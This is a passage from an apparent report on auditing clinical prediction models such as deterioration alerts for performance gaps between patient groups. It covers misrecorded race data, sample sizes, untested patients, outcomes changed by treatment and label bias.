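Software can also look for groups in which a model performs badly, without anyone naming them in advance. Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, tried this on a model that predicts patient deterioration, using data from 60,998 hospital stays. They built the model themselves to imitate one in use at 19 hospitals, so their results don't measure the original's performance.

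The model had an overall AUROC of 0.986, which is the probability that it gives a higher score to a random patient who deteriorates than to a random patient who does not. The software estimated how badly the model did for patients with each combination of 91 traits, mostly illnesses, and picked out the tenth of stays where it did worst. A second algorithm described the patients in that tenth with simple rules of up to three traits. After statistical checks, 13 groups remained. The worst, 562 patients with anaemia and nonspecific lung disease, had an AUROC of 0.81. Nine of the 13 groups involved more than one trait, so comparing patients one trait at a time would not have found them.

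Part of the drop may be unavoidable, because ranking patients who are all seriously ill is harder than telling them apart from healthier ones. But some of it was avoidable, since the model improved in the group where it had done worst after the researchers retrained it with more patients from that group.

*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) instead uses a tree that repeatedly splits patients by traits that separate good model performance from bad. In six models that predict death after a heart attack, the splits consistently involved age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure.

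A search through enough patient groups will flag some by chance. Subbaswamy and colleagues compared their method with an exhaustive search of 34,716 combinations of one or two traits. If the model had worked equally well for everyone, testing each combination at the usual 5% level would still have wrongly flagged about 1,700 as poorly served. Researchers can correct for this, as Subbaswamy and colleagues did, but a hospital should still check that the result holds in new patients before acting on it.

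### How a hospital knows who belongs to a group

Nearly every patient record includes age and sex, but reliable data on race and ethnicity are harder to get. The usual standard is the patient's own answer, and hospital records often differ from it. In *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems*, Freed, Bogan and colleagues (2024) asked 4,333 parents in Michigan for their child's race and compared the answers with the record. The two matched exactly for between 41% and 78% of children, depending on the health system, and for 79% to 88% after the categories were merged into five or six. The researchers note that staff may feel uncomfortable asking and enter their own impression instead.

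The records missed Black children more often than they wrongly labeled other children as Black. At least 97% of children recorded as Black were Black according to their parents, but only 71% to 91% of the children whose parents called them Black were recorded that way. In the system with the lowest figure, 77 Black children were not recorded as Black. Of these, 38 were listed as "other", 16 were listed as White, and 22 had no race recorded.

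If the wrong patients appear in a group, its measured performance moves towards that of the group they came from. Suppose that a fifth of the deteriorations recorded under group B belong to group A patients, for whom the alert works as well as it does for the rest of group A. Group B's measured sensitivity becomes

0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 80% = 68%

and the gap shrinks from 15 points to 12. More generally, if a share b of the events recorded under B belong to A, and a share a of those recorded under A belong to B, then

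measured gap = true gap × (1 − a − b)

The mislabelled share of a group can be much higher than a fifth. In *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information*, Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026) linked the primary care records of 5.86 million Americans to their Census answers. The two sources disagreed for 8% of patients overall, but the study's counts imply that about four in five patients whom the health records listed as Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander gave the Census a different answer. If group B's records were that inaccurate, its measured sensitivity would be 77%, and a 15-point gap would look like 3 points.

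Census answers aren't always accurate either. Ouyang and colleagues found that 5% of people gave different answers to two Census Bureau surveys a few years apart, and some people change how they describe themselves. But much of the disagreement between the Census and health records came from the health records. Large practices that had recorded no multiracial patients accounted for 86% of the patients who were multiracial in the Census but had one race in their health record. Those practices' forms probably didn't offer a multiracial option.

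The formula assumes that patients recorded in the wrong group are typical of their true group, which may not be true. In the same data, type 2 diabetes was most common among patients whom both the health records and the Census listed as Pacific Islanders. Switching from the health records to the Census raised the difference in diabetes rates between Pacific Islander and White patients from 1.4 to 5.5 percentage points.

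Missing answers cause a similar problem. The health records lacked race and ethnicity for 19% of patients overall, but for 18% of White patients, 35% of Asian patients and 39% of Pacific Islanders. If the example hospital lacked this information for 35% of group B, it could use only 104 of the group's 160 deteriorations. The loss would also distort the measured gap between groups if the alert worked differently for patients with blank records. Hospitals should report these patients as a separate "not recorded" group, which at least shows whether the alert does worse for them.

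Poor records can hide large inequalities. According to the 2026 review *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research*, weak ethnicity data in Scotland's health service hid a 68% higher risk of COVID-19 among White Gypsy/Travellers.

### Neighbourhoods, surnames and addresses

When a hospital has no record of a trait, it may use the patient's address instead. Indices of deprivation or social vulnerability score small areas on factors such as income and housing, and the evaluation of CHARTwatch, a deterioration alert in Toronto, used neighbourhood measures like these. They describe the area rather than the patient, and many poor patients live in better-off areas. Suppose that poor patients account for 30% of the deteriorations in deprived areas and 10% of those elsewhere. If the alert's sensitivity depends on the patient's own poverty and not on the area, a 15-point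 gap in sensitivity between poor patients and others will appear as a 3-point gap between deprived areas and the rest.

The most common method of estimating patients' race in the US is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with census data on the racial make-up of people with the patient's surname and adjusts for where the patient lives. If 30% of people with a surname belong to group B, and members of B are twice as likely as other people to live in the patient's area, the probability that the patient belongs to B rises from 30% to 46%. Insurers rely heavily on this method. In *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Out-of-Pocket Spending for Maternity Care*, a large Massachusetts insurer had self-reported race for 19% of the members studied, and an extended version of BISG estimated it for the other 81%.

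BISG is good at telling the four largest groups in the US apart. *Trends in medical debt in the United States* reports concordance statistics, which work like AUROC, of 0.93 to 0.95 for White, Black, Hispanic, and Asian and Pacific Islander people. *Racial and ethnic disparities in workers' compensation claims rates* reports that BISG is less reliable for American Indian, Alaska Native and multiracial people, and that its designers did not intend it to label individuals.

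Even if a hospital can guess patients' race well, it may not be able to detect a disparity. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) proves that surnames and addresses generally cannot determine the size of a disparity, however many patients there are. This is because the hospital has flags, outcomes and addresses, and the census has race and addresses, but no dataset has race and flags for the same person.

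Suppose that the alert flagged 50 of 100 patients who deteriorated, and that each of the 100 had a 30% probability of belonging to group B. About 30 of them are in group B, but the alert might have flagged all of those 30 or none, so its sensitivity for the group could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. If the probability were 95%, about 95 would be in group B, including between 45 and 50 of the flagged patients, and the sensitivity would be between 47% and 53%. The method is therefore useful only when names and addresses predict almost perfectly either a person's race or whether the alert flags them.

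Kallus and colleagues calculated such ranges for two real datasets that also recorded people's race. For mortgage approvals, they used county and income to infer race, and every range was wide and included zero. The second dataset covered 4,891 patients on warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose depends partly on genes that also vary with ancestry. When they used genes to infer race, the ranges showed clearly that a dosing algorithm was less likely to identify Asian patients who needed a high dose. Even when they used both genes and current medications, the ranges did not show whether the algorithm favoured White or Black patients.

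Hospitals that use BISG should report the range. The common shortcut of putting each person in their most likely group and calculating the gap as usual can exaggerate or shrink the gap. Kallus and colleagues cite two studies of mortgages in which guessed race tended to overstate the true disparity. One reason is that people assigned to a minority group tend to live where that group is concentrated, and lenders may treat applicants from those areas differently.

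### What privacy law permits

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts ethnic origin, religion, sexual orientation and health in a special category of data, and bans their use unless an exception applies. A hospital may be able to rely on the patient's explicit consent, or on exceptions for managing health services, ensuring the quality and safety of care, and research. Several of these need a basis in EU or national law, so what a hospital can do varies between countries. Age and sex are not in the special category.

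The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also lets providers of high-risk systems use special-category data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not work. They must restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties and delete it afterwards. Providers are the organisations that develop the systems or put them on the market, so the 2024 wording did not cover a hospital that only uses an alert it bought.

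American law is more permissive for a hospital's own monitoring. HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law, lets a hospital use its patients' records, including race, to assess and improve the quality of care without asking each patient. (American lenders, as Kallus and colleagues point out, are not allowed to collect race for credit cards or car loans.) Research generally requires the patient's authorisation or a waiver from a review board. To share records with other hospitals for a joint analysis, a hospital would normally remove identifying details first. The shared records can include race but not names or street addresses, so the hospital has to do any guessing of race from surnames before it shares them.

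### How many patients are enough

Only patients who deteriorate tell a hospital anything about sensitivity. Group B has 2,000 admissions a year but 160 deteriorations, or about 13 a month. With s for a group's sensitivity and n for its number of deteriorations, the standard error of the gap, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is

standard error = √( s_A(1 − s_A)/n_A + s_B(1 − s_B)/n_B )

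The 95% interval is the measured gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For one month, with 75 deteriorations in group A and 13 in group B, the standard error is about 14 points and the interval is plus or minus 27 points. It would not be unusual for the alert to appear to work better for group B in a given month.

The minimum detectable gap is the smallest true gap that the data would reveal with a stated probability, usually 80%:

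minimum detectable gap = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error

The 1.96 limits false findings to 5%, and the 0.84 supplies the 80% probability.

| Data | Deteriorations in group B | 95% interval for the gap | Minimum detectable gap | Chance of detecting the 15-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 13 | ±27 points | 39 points | 19% |
| Three months | 40 | ±16 points | 22 points | 47% |
| One year | 160 | ±8 points | 11 points | 96% |
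| Three years | 480 | ±5 points | 6 points | over 99% |

The formulas are approximate, and rough for 13 cases. Halving the interval takes four times as many patients, and they have to come from group B, because even an unlimited supply of group A patients would narrow the one-year interval only from 7.8 points to 7.4.

Other measures need less time. The false alarm rate depends on patients who do not deteriorate. Group B has 1,840 of them a year, so a year's data give the gap in false alarm rates to within about 1.4 points. Calibration takes longer to check. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, report a rule of thumb of at least 200 events and 200 non-events for a calibration curve, which would take 15 months to collect for group B. They prefer a calculation tailored to the model. They also show by simulation why small samples mislead.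 Across repeated samples of 100 patients for a perfectly calibrated deterioration model, the observed risk among patients with a predicted risk of about 90% ranged from 60% to 100%.

Roy and colleagues use a simpler formula for the minimum detectable gap, which assumes both groups are the size of the smaller one. In their simulated audit of 16 diseases, the gap between age groups averaged 11 points and was not statistically significant for any disease. But the minimum detectable gap for age was 33 points, so the audit had little chance of detecting an 11-point gap. They advise printing the minimum detectable gap beside every result. This takes little effort and would stop a committee from reading "no significant difference" as "no difference".

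Few subgroup analyses would have enough patients. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compared how well two kinds of clinical model ranked patients, and only 57 of its 156 subgroups were large enough for an adequate test.

### The Deterioration Index by patient group

In Byrd and colleagues' validation of Epic's Deterioration Index, some patient groups had very few deteriorations even though the dataset included 13,918 hospital stays. Of the 1,436 deteriorations, 1,195 were in White patients, 104 in Black patients, 43 in Asian patients, 33 in American Indian or Alaska Native patients and 24 in Hispanic patients. Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients had two, as did Middle Eastern or North African patients.

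In a group with 33 deteriorations, chance alone can move sensitivity by up to 17 percentage points either way. The low ratio for American Indian or Alaska Native patients (0.64) is therefore little more than a reason to collect more data.

The difference between age groups was larger. Sensitivity in patients under 60 was 0.56 times that in older patients, although flags for the younger patients were correct 1.56 times as often. A threshold that suits older patients may be too high for younger ones, whose scores could be lower. A hospital that looked only at race and ethnicity would have missed the largest gap in sensitivity the study reported.

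The model also performed badly for patients who chose not to disclose their ethnicity. Their sensitivity ratio was 0.76, and they had the worst combined result on the three measures Byrd and colleagues used. With 108 deteriorations, this group was larger than most of the named minority groups, but many audits would have discarded it as missing data.

To get usable numbers, Byrd and colleagues reduced more than 100 recorded ethnicities to "Hispanic" and "other", and split age only at 60. They also tried combining traits, for example to study young Black women, but judged the results unreliable because many combinations had few or no patients.

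### Combining traits

Combinations of patient groups are worth monitoring because a system may work acceptably for women and for Black patients overall but fail Black women. Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term intersectionality for discrimination that neither race nor sex alone explains. Roy and colleagues cite a 2021 study of chest X-ray software in which patients in more than one disadvantaged group had the highest rates of missed disease.

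Each added trait divides the patients into smaller groups. If the example hospital splits group B by sex, three age bands and whether the patient speaks English, it gets 12 cells, each with an average of 13 deteriorations a year. A year of data on one cell is then about as informative as a month of data on all of group B. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example, with test data on 5,000 patients with diabetes, of whom 2,689 were women. Of these women, 620 were over 80, and six of those 620 were Hispanic.

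Some cells are so small that no result could be conclusive. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this limit for different group sizes. The example alert flags 13.5% of group A. If the true flag rate were the same in a cell of 20 patients, there would still be a 5.5% chance that the alert flagged none of them. Even zero flags would therefore not meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

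The conclusion about such a cell depends on where the burden of proof lies. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) contrasts an optimist, who presumes that a model is fair until the data show otherwise, with a pessimist, who presumes the opposite. Suppose the alert catches about 65% of ten deteriorations in one cell. The data are compatible with a true sensitivity from 40% to 90%, so neither has to change their mind. Standard significance tests use the optimist's presumption, so in practice the smallest groups nearly always pass.

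### Getting more out of small numbers

Hospitals that use the same alert can pool their results. Five hospitals like the example would have 800 deteriorations in group B each year, which narrows the interval from 8 points to 3.5 and lowers the minimum detectable gap to 5 points. They can do this without exchanging patient records if each sends the number of deteriorations in each group and how many of them the alert flagged, although very small counts can still identify someone. Pooling works best when the hospitals use the same threshold and define deterioration in the same way. Even then, the average can hide a much wider gap at one hospital, so each should keep checking its own figures.

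A longer window also adds patients, but it delays the detection of changes. If group B's sensitivity is 65% for two years and drops to 54% in the third, the three-year figure is still 61%. Checking a short window every month produces false alarms unless the hospital sets its limits to allow for repeated testing.

Statistical borrowing uses information from related groups. In its simplest form, the estimate for a small group is a weighted average of the group's own result and what similar groups would lead one to expect:

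estimate = w × own result + (1 − w) × expected result

w = (variance between groups)/(variance between groups + variance from chance)

Suppose the alert catches five of ten deteriorations in one patient group, while related groups suggest a sensitivity of 75%. Chance typically moves a result based on ten cases by about 14 percentage points. If true sensitivities differ between groups by about 8 points, the weight w on the group's own data is about a quarter, and the estimated sensitivity is 69%. With 200 deteriorations, w would be about 0.87, so the estimate would depend mostly on the group's own data.

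Herlihy and colleagues do this with a regression. It estimates the result for Hispanic women over 80 from the results for women, for Hispanic patients and for people over 80, plus an extra term for that particular combination. A penalty keeps the extra term small unless the data support a larger one. In their tests on real and partly simulated data, this was considerably more accurate than calculating each group's result separately, especially for small groups.

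The weakness of borrowing is that it assumes small groups resemble related groups. If the alert fails Hispanic women over 80 for a reason that affects no one else, the method will pull their result towards normal and help hide the kind of failure an intersectional analysis is supposed to find. Herlihy and colleagues' extra term lets a large enough group override the assumption, but a group of six patients is too small. A clinician will probably learn more by reading all six charts than a statistician can by analysing the data.

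## Outcomes that go unrecorded or are changed by treatment

To calculate an error rate for any patient group, a hospital has to link its prediction log to its medical records. The log holds each patient's score, the time, the model version and whether staff saw a flag. The medical records hold deaths, transfers, test results and diagnoses. The hospital checks whether the records show the predicted event within a set period, such as the 24 hours after the score. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), an American non-profit, describes this linking as resource-intensive.

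Even if every entry is true, the joined data can give the wrong error rate. The outcome may not have happened yet, nobody may have tested for it, or treatment may have prevented it. (Entries that are false cause separate problems.)

### Outcomes that take months

A hospital can check a deterioration alert within days. A prediction of 30-day readmission takes a month to check, and a breast screening tool can take years, because a cancer it missed may be found only at the woman's next screen or when she notices a lump. If a tool starts to fail one group of patients, the failure may continue for that long before it appears in the hospital's data.

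If a hospital calculates the error rate for March's discharges on 10 April, it will count the early readmissions but few of the later ones. A group whose patients tend to come back later will then seem to have fewer missed cases than it does. The hospital should wait until the readmission window has closed for every patient it counts.

Checking the model against an earlier outcome can shorten the wait. Feng and colleagues (2022) suggest testing how well a model of 30-day survival predicts 5-day survival, as an early warning. This works only if whatever makes the 30-day predictions worse also makes the 5-day predictions worse. Deaths in the fourth week may depend more on what happens after discharge, so the model could get worse at predicting them while its 5-day performance stays the same.

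### Signals that need no outcome

On the day of the prediction, a hospital can already look for input drift, a change in the data going into the model, such as older patients or more missing blood tests. It can also track the alert rate, the share of patients the system flags. Both are easy to compute for each patient group, but neither measures errors. Input drift does not always reduce accuracy, which can also fall without it. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a scoping review, calls the relation between such signals and actual performance "highly unpredictable".

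The example hospital shows how little an alert rate can reveal. Suppose again that in its second year the alert catches 18 fewer deteriorations in group B, so that sensitivity falls from 65% to 54%. Flags in group B fall from 288 to 270, or from 14.4% of patients to 13.5%, a change that chance alone could easily produce from one year to the next.

Disagreement between models is a more informative signal. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Stanford for monitoring commercial radiology software, whose inner workings the hospital cannot see. The researchers trained five models of their own to detect bleeding in the brain on CT scans. Each model reads every scan independently, and the monitoring system counts how many agree with the commercial product. If few agree, the radiologist knows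 to examine that scan more closely.

They tested the method on 2,919 scans, and the results below are for a product cleared by the FDA.

| | Product correct | Product wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with the product | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 35% |

Disagreement helps identify doubtful scans, but all five models agreed with the product on 138 of its 592 errors (23%). Most of these errors involved very faint bleeds or features that closely resembled bleeding. If such scans were more common in one patient group, that group could have both high agreement and a high error rate.

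Fang and colleagues also propose tracking agreement over days, weeks or months, since a shift might mean that the product's performance has changed, but they did not test this use. A fall in agreement could equally mean that the five models have got worse or that the scans have become harder to read. Among scans without bleeding, agreement depended partly on the patient's age and how the head was turned. Stanford HAI adds that the monitoring method performed differently by gender, age and race. So if agreement is lower in group B, radiologists still need to read a sample of that group's scans to find out which models are making the errors.

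Dolin and colleagues, who developed statistical tests for deployed systems, say the field's open problems include working with scarce labels and identifying the affected subgroup.

### Patients nobody tested

Deaths and transfers to intensive care are hard to overlook, but many other outcomes, including sepsis, are recorded only if somebody orders a test. Staff have more reason to order one for a patient the system has flagged. Checking some patients' outcomes more often than others' is called selective verification. Statisticians have studied this problem since at least the 1980s, when it concerned diagnostic tests whose results determined who had a biopsy.

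Suppose that nobody ever diagnoses half of the 56 deteriorations that the example alert misses in group B. The record then shows 104 caught and 28 missed, and group B's measured sensitivity is

104/(104 + 28) = 79%

Group A's is 80%, so the 15-point gap has almost disappeared in the record, although neither the alert nor the care has changed. Group B also looks healthier, with 6.6% of patients recorded as deteriorating instead of 8%.

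Equal testing in the two groups wouldn't fully solve this. If half of group A's missed deteriorations also went undiagnosed, its measured sensitivity would rise to 89%, and the gap would be 10 points instead of 15. Missed cases are a larger share of all deteriorations in group B, so leaving half of them undiagnosed raises its measured sensitivity more.

*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, 2022) uses the term "disparate censorship" for differences in testing rates between patient groups. Developers often label untested patients as not having the disease, so a model trained on those labels can learn to underestimate risk in the group that gets fewer tests. A hospital that monitors the model against the same labels will not see the error.

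In *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) compared how often Black and White emergency patients were tested at hospitals in Boston and Michigan. They matched patients on age, sex, main complaint and triage score. In Boston, 10.3% of White patients and 9.5% of Black patients had a blood culture, which doctors use to look for serious infection. Black patients were tested more often for troponin, a sign of heart damage (19.3%, compared with 17.2% of White patients). The Michigan results were similar. A hospital therefore can't assume that a given group is undertested for everything.

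These differences are much smaller than the one in the example. If staff diagnosed the deteriorations the alert missed in group B 8% less often than they should, roughly the relative difference in blood cultures, measured sensitivity would be 67% instead of the true 65%. But the study's rates are averages over all emergency visits, and testing could differ more among the patients a particular alert fails to flag.

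The problem is clearer in screening programmes. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reviews software that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays. In a large project in the Philippines, most people whose X-rays the software marked as clear never had a laboratory test, so the project could only estimate how many cases the software had missed. In a survey in Lesotho, different assumptions about untested people changed the estimated share of the population with tuberculosis from 0.83% to 2.72%. Testing people once may not be enough either, because one routine sputum test found only 7 of 23 cases among people living with a tuberculosis patient.

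Studies of breast screening have the same weakness. According to *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 review of 13 studies, only seven linked women with a negative screen to a cancer registry. The other six reported only the cancers that screening had found.

### Outcomes that treatment prevented

An alert is meant to get patients treated before they deteriorate. When the treatment works, the deterioration never happens, and the correct prediction is recorded as a false alarm. If staff prevented every deterioration the alert predicted, its measured sensitivity would be zero.

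Suppose that flags lead to treatment that prevents a third of the caught deteriorations in group A but only a tenth in group B, perhaps because staff respond to group B more slowly. In group A, 480 of the 720 caught events still happen. In group B, about 94 of the 104 do. Measured sensitivity becomes

group A: 480/(480 + 180) = 73%

group B: 94/(94 + 56) = 63%

The gap narrows from 15 points to 10 because group A received better care. A committee that saw only these figures might congratulate itself on progress towards equality. (A prediction can also help to bring about the outcome it predicts, which flatters the model instead.)

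Selective verification and treatment can occur together, in which case the alert would appear to work better for group B than for group A (last column of the table).

| | True figure | Half of B's misses undiagnosed | Treatment prevents some events | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, group A | 80% | 80% | 73% | 73% |
| Sensitivity, group B | 65% | 79% | 63% | 77% |
| Positive predictive value, group A | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
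| Positive predictive value, group B | 36% | 36% | 33% | 33% |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate, group A | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate, group B | 3.3% | 1.6% | 3.3% | 1.6% |

Cases that the model missed and nobody diagnosed do not affect positive predictive value, as long as staff check every flagged patient. Events that staff prevented by responding to an alert do not affect the share of unflagged patients who deteriorate, unless the alert system also changes the care of unflagged patients. For example, nurses might watch them less closely. Neither figure can replace sensitivity, but each is worth reporting when the hospital suspects that the other is inaccurate.

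Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated how treatment affects the measured performance of a published model that uses hospital records. They took real patients whom the model had flagged but nobody had treated, and assumed that some were treated and that the treatment worked for some of those. As the proportion treated and the proportion of treatments that worked both rose towards 100%, the model's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, far worse than guessing, although its predictions had not changed. A hospital that mistook such a fall for a fault in the model might retrain or abandon a model that was helping to save lives.

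*Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) explains that leaving out the treated patients replaces outcome bias, where treatment has altered the results, with selection bias, because staff do not choose whom to treat at random. The flagged patients who went untreated may have been the ones who looked well to an experienced nurse.

### Reviewing the charts of unflagged patients

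To find undiagnosed deteriorations, clinicians can read the charts of a random sample of patients the alert did not flag. In group B, 1,684 unflagged patients have no recorded deterioration, but 28 of them did deteriorate. A random sample of 300 of their charts would contain about five such cases. Multiplying five by 1,684/300 gives the correct total, 28, but with so few cases, chance could put the estimate anywhere from about 9 to 65. The hospital would conclude that the alert's sensitivity in group B was between 53% and 74%. Reading the 300 charts at 20 minutes each would take a clinician 100 hours.

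The reviewers can find more missed cases in the same hours by reading a larger share of the charts with scores just below the threshold, where missed cases are more likely. They then have to weight the results, so if they read half of those charts and one in 20 of the rest, each missed case counts as two in the first group and 20 in the second. Chen and colleagues recommend this kind of sampling for people classified as negative by tuberculosis software, with a laboratory test instead of chart review.

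Leaving out the weights can badly distort the result, as *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* warns for samples with extra positives. Suppose the hospital reviews 100 flagged and 100 unflagged patients from group B, and the reviewers spot every deterioration. They would find about 36 among the flagged patients and three among the unflagged, which looks like a sensitivity of 92%. But the flagged patients represent 288 people and the unflagged ones 1,712. Applying the right weights brings the estimate back to about 65%.

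Chart review also misses events that nobody recorded, however many hours reviewers spend on it. If nobody measured a patient's blood pressure overnight, the chart won't show that it fell. The sure remedy is to test a random sample of unflagged patients at the time, but this costs more and subjects some healthy people to needless tests.

### Using language models to read the notes

A language model can read all 1,684 charts instead of 300. Fang and colleagues note that such models can already extract diagnoses from radiology reports, which spares radiologists much of the labelling. This is very useful for a monitoring programme that has too few recorded outcomes, but the models make errors in extraction.

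False positives are a serious problem when events are rare. Suppose a language model finds 25 of group B's 28 undiagnosed deteriorations but also wrongly reports a deterioration in 2% of the patients who had none. That adds 33 false cases, more than the number of real ones. Group B's measured sensitivity would be 104/(132 + 25 + 33), or 55%, and the hospital would measure a gap of 25 points when the true gap is 15. It is safer to use the language model to choose charts for a clinician to confirm.

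The errors can also differ between patient groups. *Graph augmented transformers improve chemotherapy toxicity symptom extraction from clinical notes*, a 2026 study, tested a language model that finds side effects of chemotherapy. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, was 0.82 for Hispanic patients and 0.64 for non-Hispanic patients. The score for Black patients was 1.00, which probably means the test included very few of them.

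Before relying on extracted outcomes, a hospital should have clinicians read a random sample of notes from each group, including notes in which the model found nothing. It should also compare flagged with unflagged patients, because notes about flagged patients may mention the alert itself, and a model could mistake "sepsis alert, patient assessed" for a diagnosis of sepsis.

### Running silently or withholding alerts

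Before launch, a hospital can run an alert silently, computing scores that staff never see. Byrd and colleagues studied the Deterioration Index this way. The alert then can't influence treatment or testing, although doctors still treat and test patients for other reasons. Chen and colleagues recommend running software updates silently too before they replace the old version. This doesn't completely remove the alert's influence on care, because staff are still acting on the old version's flags.

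Running an effective alert silently delays its benefit. If treatment prevents events at the rates in the example, about 63 preventable deteriorations occur in each silent quarter. In return, the hospital can estimate the gap between the groups to within 16 points.

After launch, the hospital can withhold a random share of flags. If it withholds one in ten, it will have about 29 flagged patients in group B each year whose care the alert did not change, and about ten of them will deteriorate. Applying their rate to all 288 flagged patients gives the number who would have deteriorated without the alert. Adding the 56 missed events gives the total number of deteriorations, of which the alert flagged about 65% (its sensitivity). With only 29 patients, the plausible range for sensitivity is about 49% to 73%. Withholding one flag in ten would also result in about 25 preventable deteriorations a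 year, nearly all in group A.

Ansari and colleagues object that withholding an alert becomes harder to defend as it becomes part of standard care, since patients without it may be at risk or receive less attention. Withholding it is easier to justify when there is real doubt about whether it helps. Evaluations based on trials that withhold an intervention from some patients usually discard the data from those who received it. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* proposes keeping that data and reweighting it to resemble data from patients who would or would not have had the event without the intervention.

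### Adjusting for treatment statistically

Causal adjustment is meant to give the same answer without withholding anything. Its simplest form is inverse weighting. If one in four flagged patients of a certain kind went untreated, each untreated patient counts as four, to also represent the three whose outcomes treatment may have changed. This method relies on two assumptions. The first, positivity, is that every kind of patient has some chance of going untreated. A good alert may violate it, because staff who trust the alert may treat every patient it flags. The second, exchangeability, is that the records contain every reason for treatment that also affects the outcome, and nobody can verify this.

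*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) compares six ways of monitoring with such adjustments. Its example is a model that predicts 30-day readmission, after which a clinician decides whether to book a follow-up appointment within five days. The six procedures combine three things to check with two sources of data, either ordinary records or records from patients whose follow-up was decided partly at random. Each procedure keeps a CUSUM, a running total of departures from the expected value, and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit.

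| What the procedure checks | Needed with randomised follow-up | Needed with ordinary records |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values | Positivity | Positivity, exchangeability and a preliminary study of who gets follow-up |
| Predictive values in each patient group | Positivity | Positivity, exchangeability and a preliminary study of who gets follow-up |
| Whether predicted risks are overconfident in any group | Neither assumption | Exchangeability |

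A prediction is overconfident if it is more extreme than the true risk, such as a predicted risk of 10% for patients who return 20% of the time. The third check compares each prediction with the outcome under the treatment the patient received, so it needs no weights.

Feng and colleagues simulated 12 versions of a sudden rise in readmissions after the first 500 patients. The versions differed in whether the rise affected patients with or without follow-up, whether it was large or small, and whether it affected everyone, a group that the hospital was monitoring, or a group that only partly matched a monitored one. A naive procedure that ignored the effect of treatment gave erratic results. It was the fastest to raise an alarm when everyone's risk rose, but partly because follow-up had already lowered the measured positive predictive value before readmissions rose. In other versions it was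 among the slowest.

Of the six adjusted procedures, those that checked for overconfidence were consistently the best at detecting the change. Randomising follow-up sped up detection when the change affected patients with follow-up, who were less common in ordinary practice, but slowed it when the change affected patients without follow-up. Feng and colleagues conclude that checking for overconfidence in ordinary records is a reasonable choice for this model. Hospitals can do this without randomisation or a preliminary study. However, an alarm is hard to interpret because it may come from a very small group of patients or from a model that was poorly calibrated from the start.

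These procedures detect that performance has changed but do not estimate by how much, as Ansari and colleagues point out. A hospital that wants to know whether a gap is 10 points or 15 needs an estimate. Their own method adds the prevented events back in:

sensitivity = 1 − missed events/(recorded events + prevented events)

The hospital can estimate how many deteriorations the alert prevented by multiplying the number of extra patients treated because of it by the average reduction in their risk. If an extra 800 patients a year in group A received early treatment, and this lowered their risk by an average of 30 percentage points, the alert prevented 240 deteriorations. The hospital recorded another 660, of which the alert missed 180. The total is therefore 900, and the alert's sensitivity is 1 − 180/900, or 80%, which is the correct value.

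The hospital has to estimate the effect of treatment from its own records or from trials, and separately for each group if care differs. In this example, an error in that estimate has a fairly small effect on the result. If treatment lowered risk by 20 points and the hospital assumed 30, the result would be about two points too high. The error grows with the number of extra patients treated.

In a simulation of a million patients, the corrected figures closely tracked the true ones, while uncorrected sensitivity was off by about 40% of its value when the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points. But the simulated clinicians never based treatment on factors that affected the outcome and were missing from the data. Real nurses and doctors routinely do, for example when a patient looks grey. The method also assumes that a model makes one prediction per patient and influences care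 only by flagging patients. The Deterioration Index meets neither condition, because its score updates every 15 minutes on a screen anyone can read.

The adjustment also doesn't help with patients nobody tested. If half of group B's missed deteriorations are undiagnosed, the formula gives 1 − 28/132, or 79%, the same misleading figure as before. A hospital that adjusts for treatment still has to read the charts of unflagged patients.

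## Records that are wrong more often for some groups

Label bias means that recorded outcomes depart from the truth in different ways for different groups. When a label is wrong, a correct prediction can count as an error and an incorrect one as a success. Label bias is hardest to notice when the model learned from the same kind of record, because the model and the label then tend to be wrong about the same patients. Since the predictions match the records, the hospital can report equal performance for two groups while patients in one of them go without care they need.

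### Cost as a stand-in for illness

The best-known case is the risk score that Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. American health systems and insurers use such scores to choose patients for care management programmes, which offer people with complex illnesses help such as dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

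The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The software used the previous year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the current year. A score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the programme, while a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider enrolling them.

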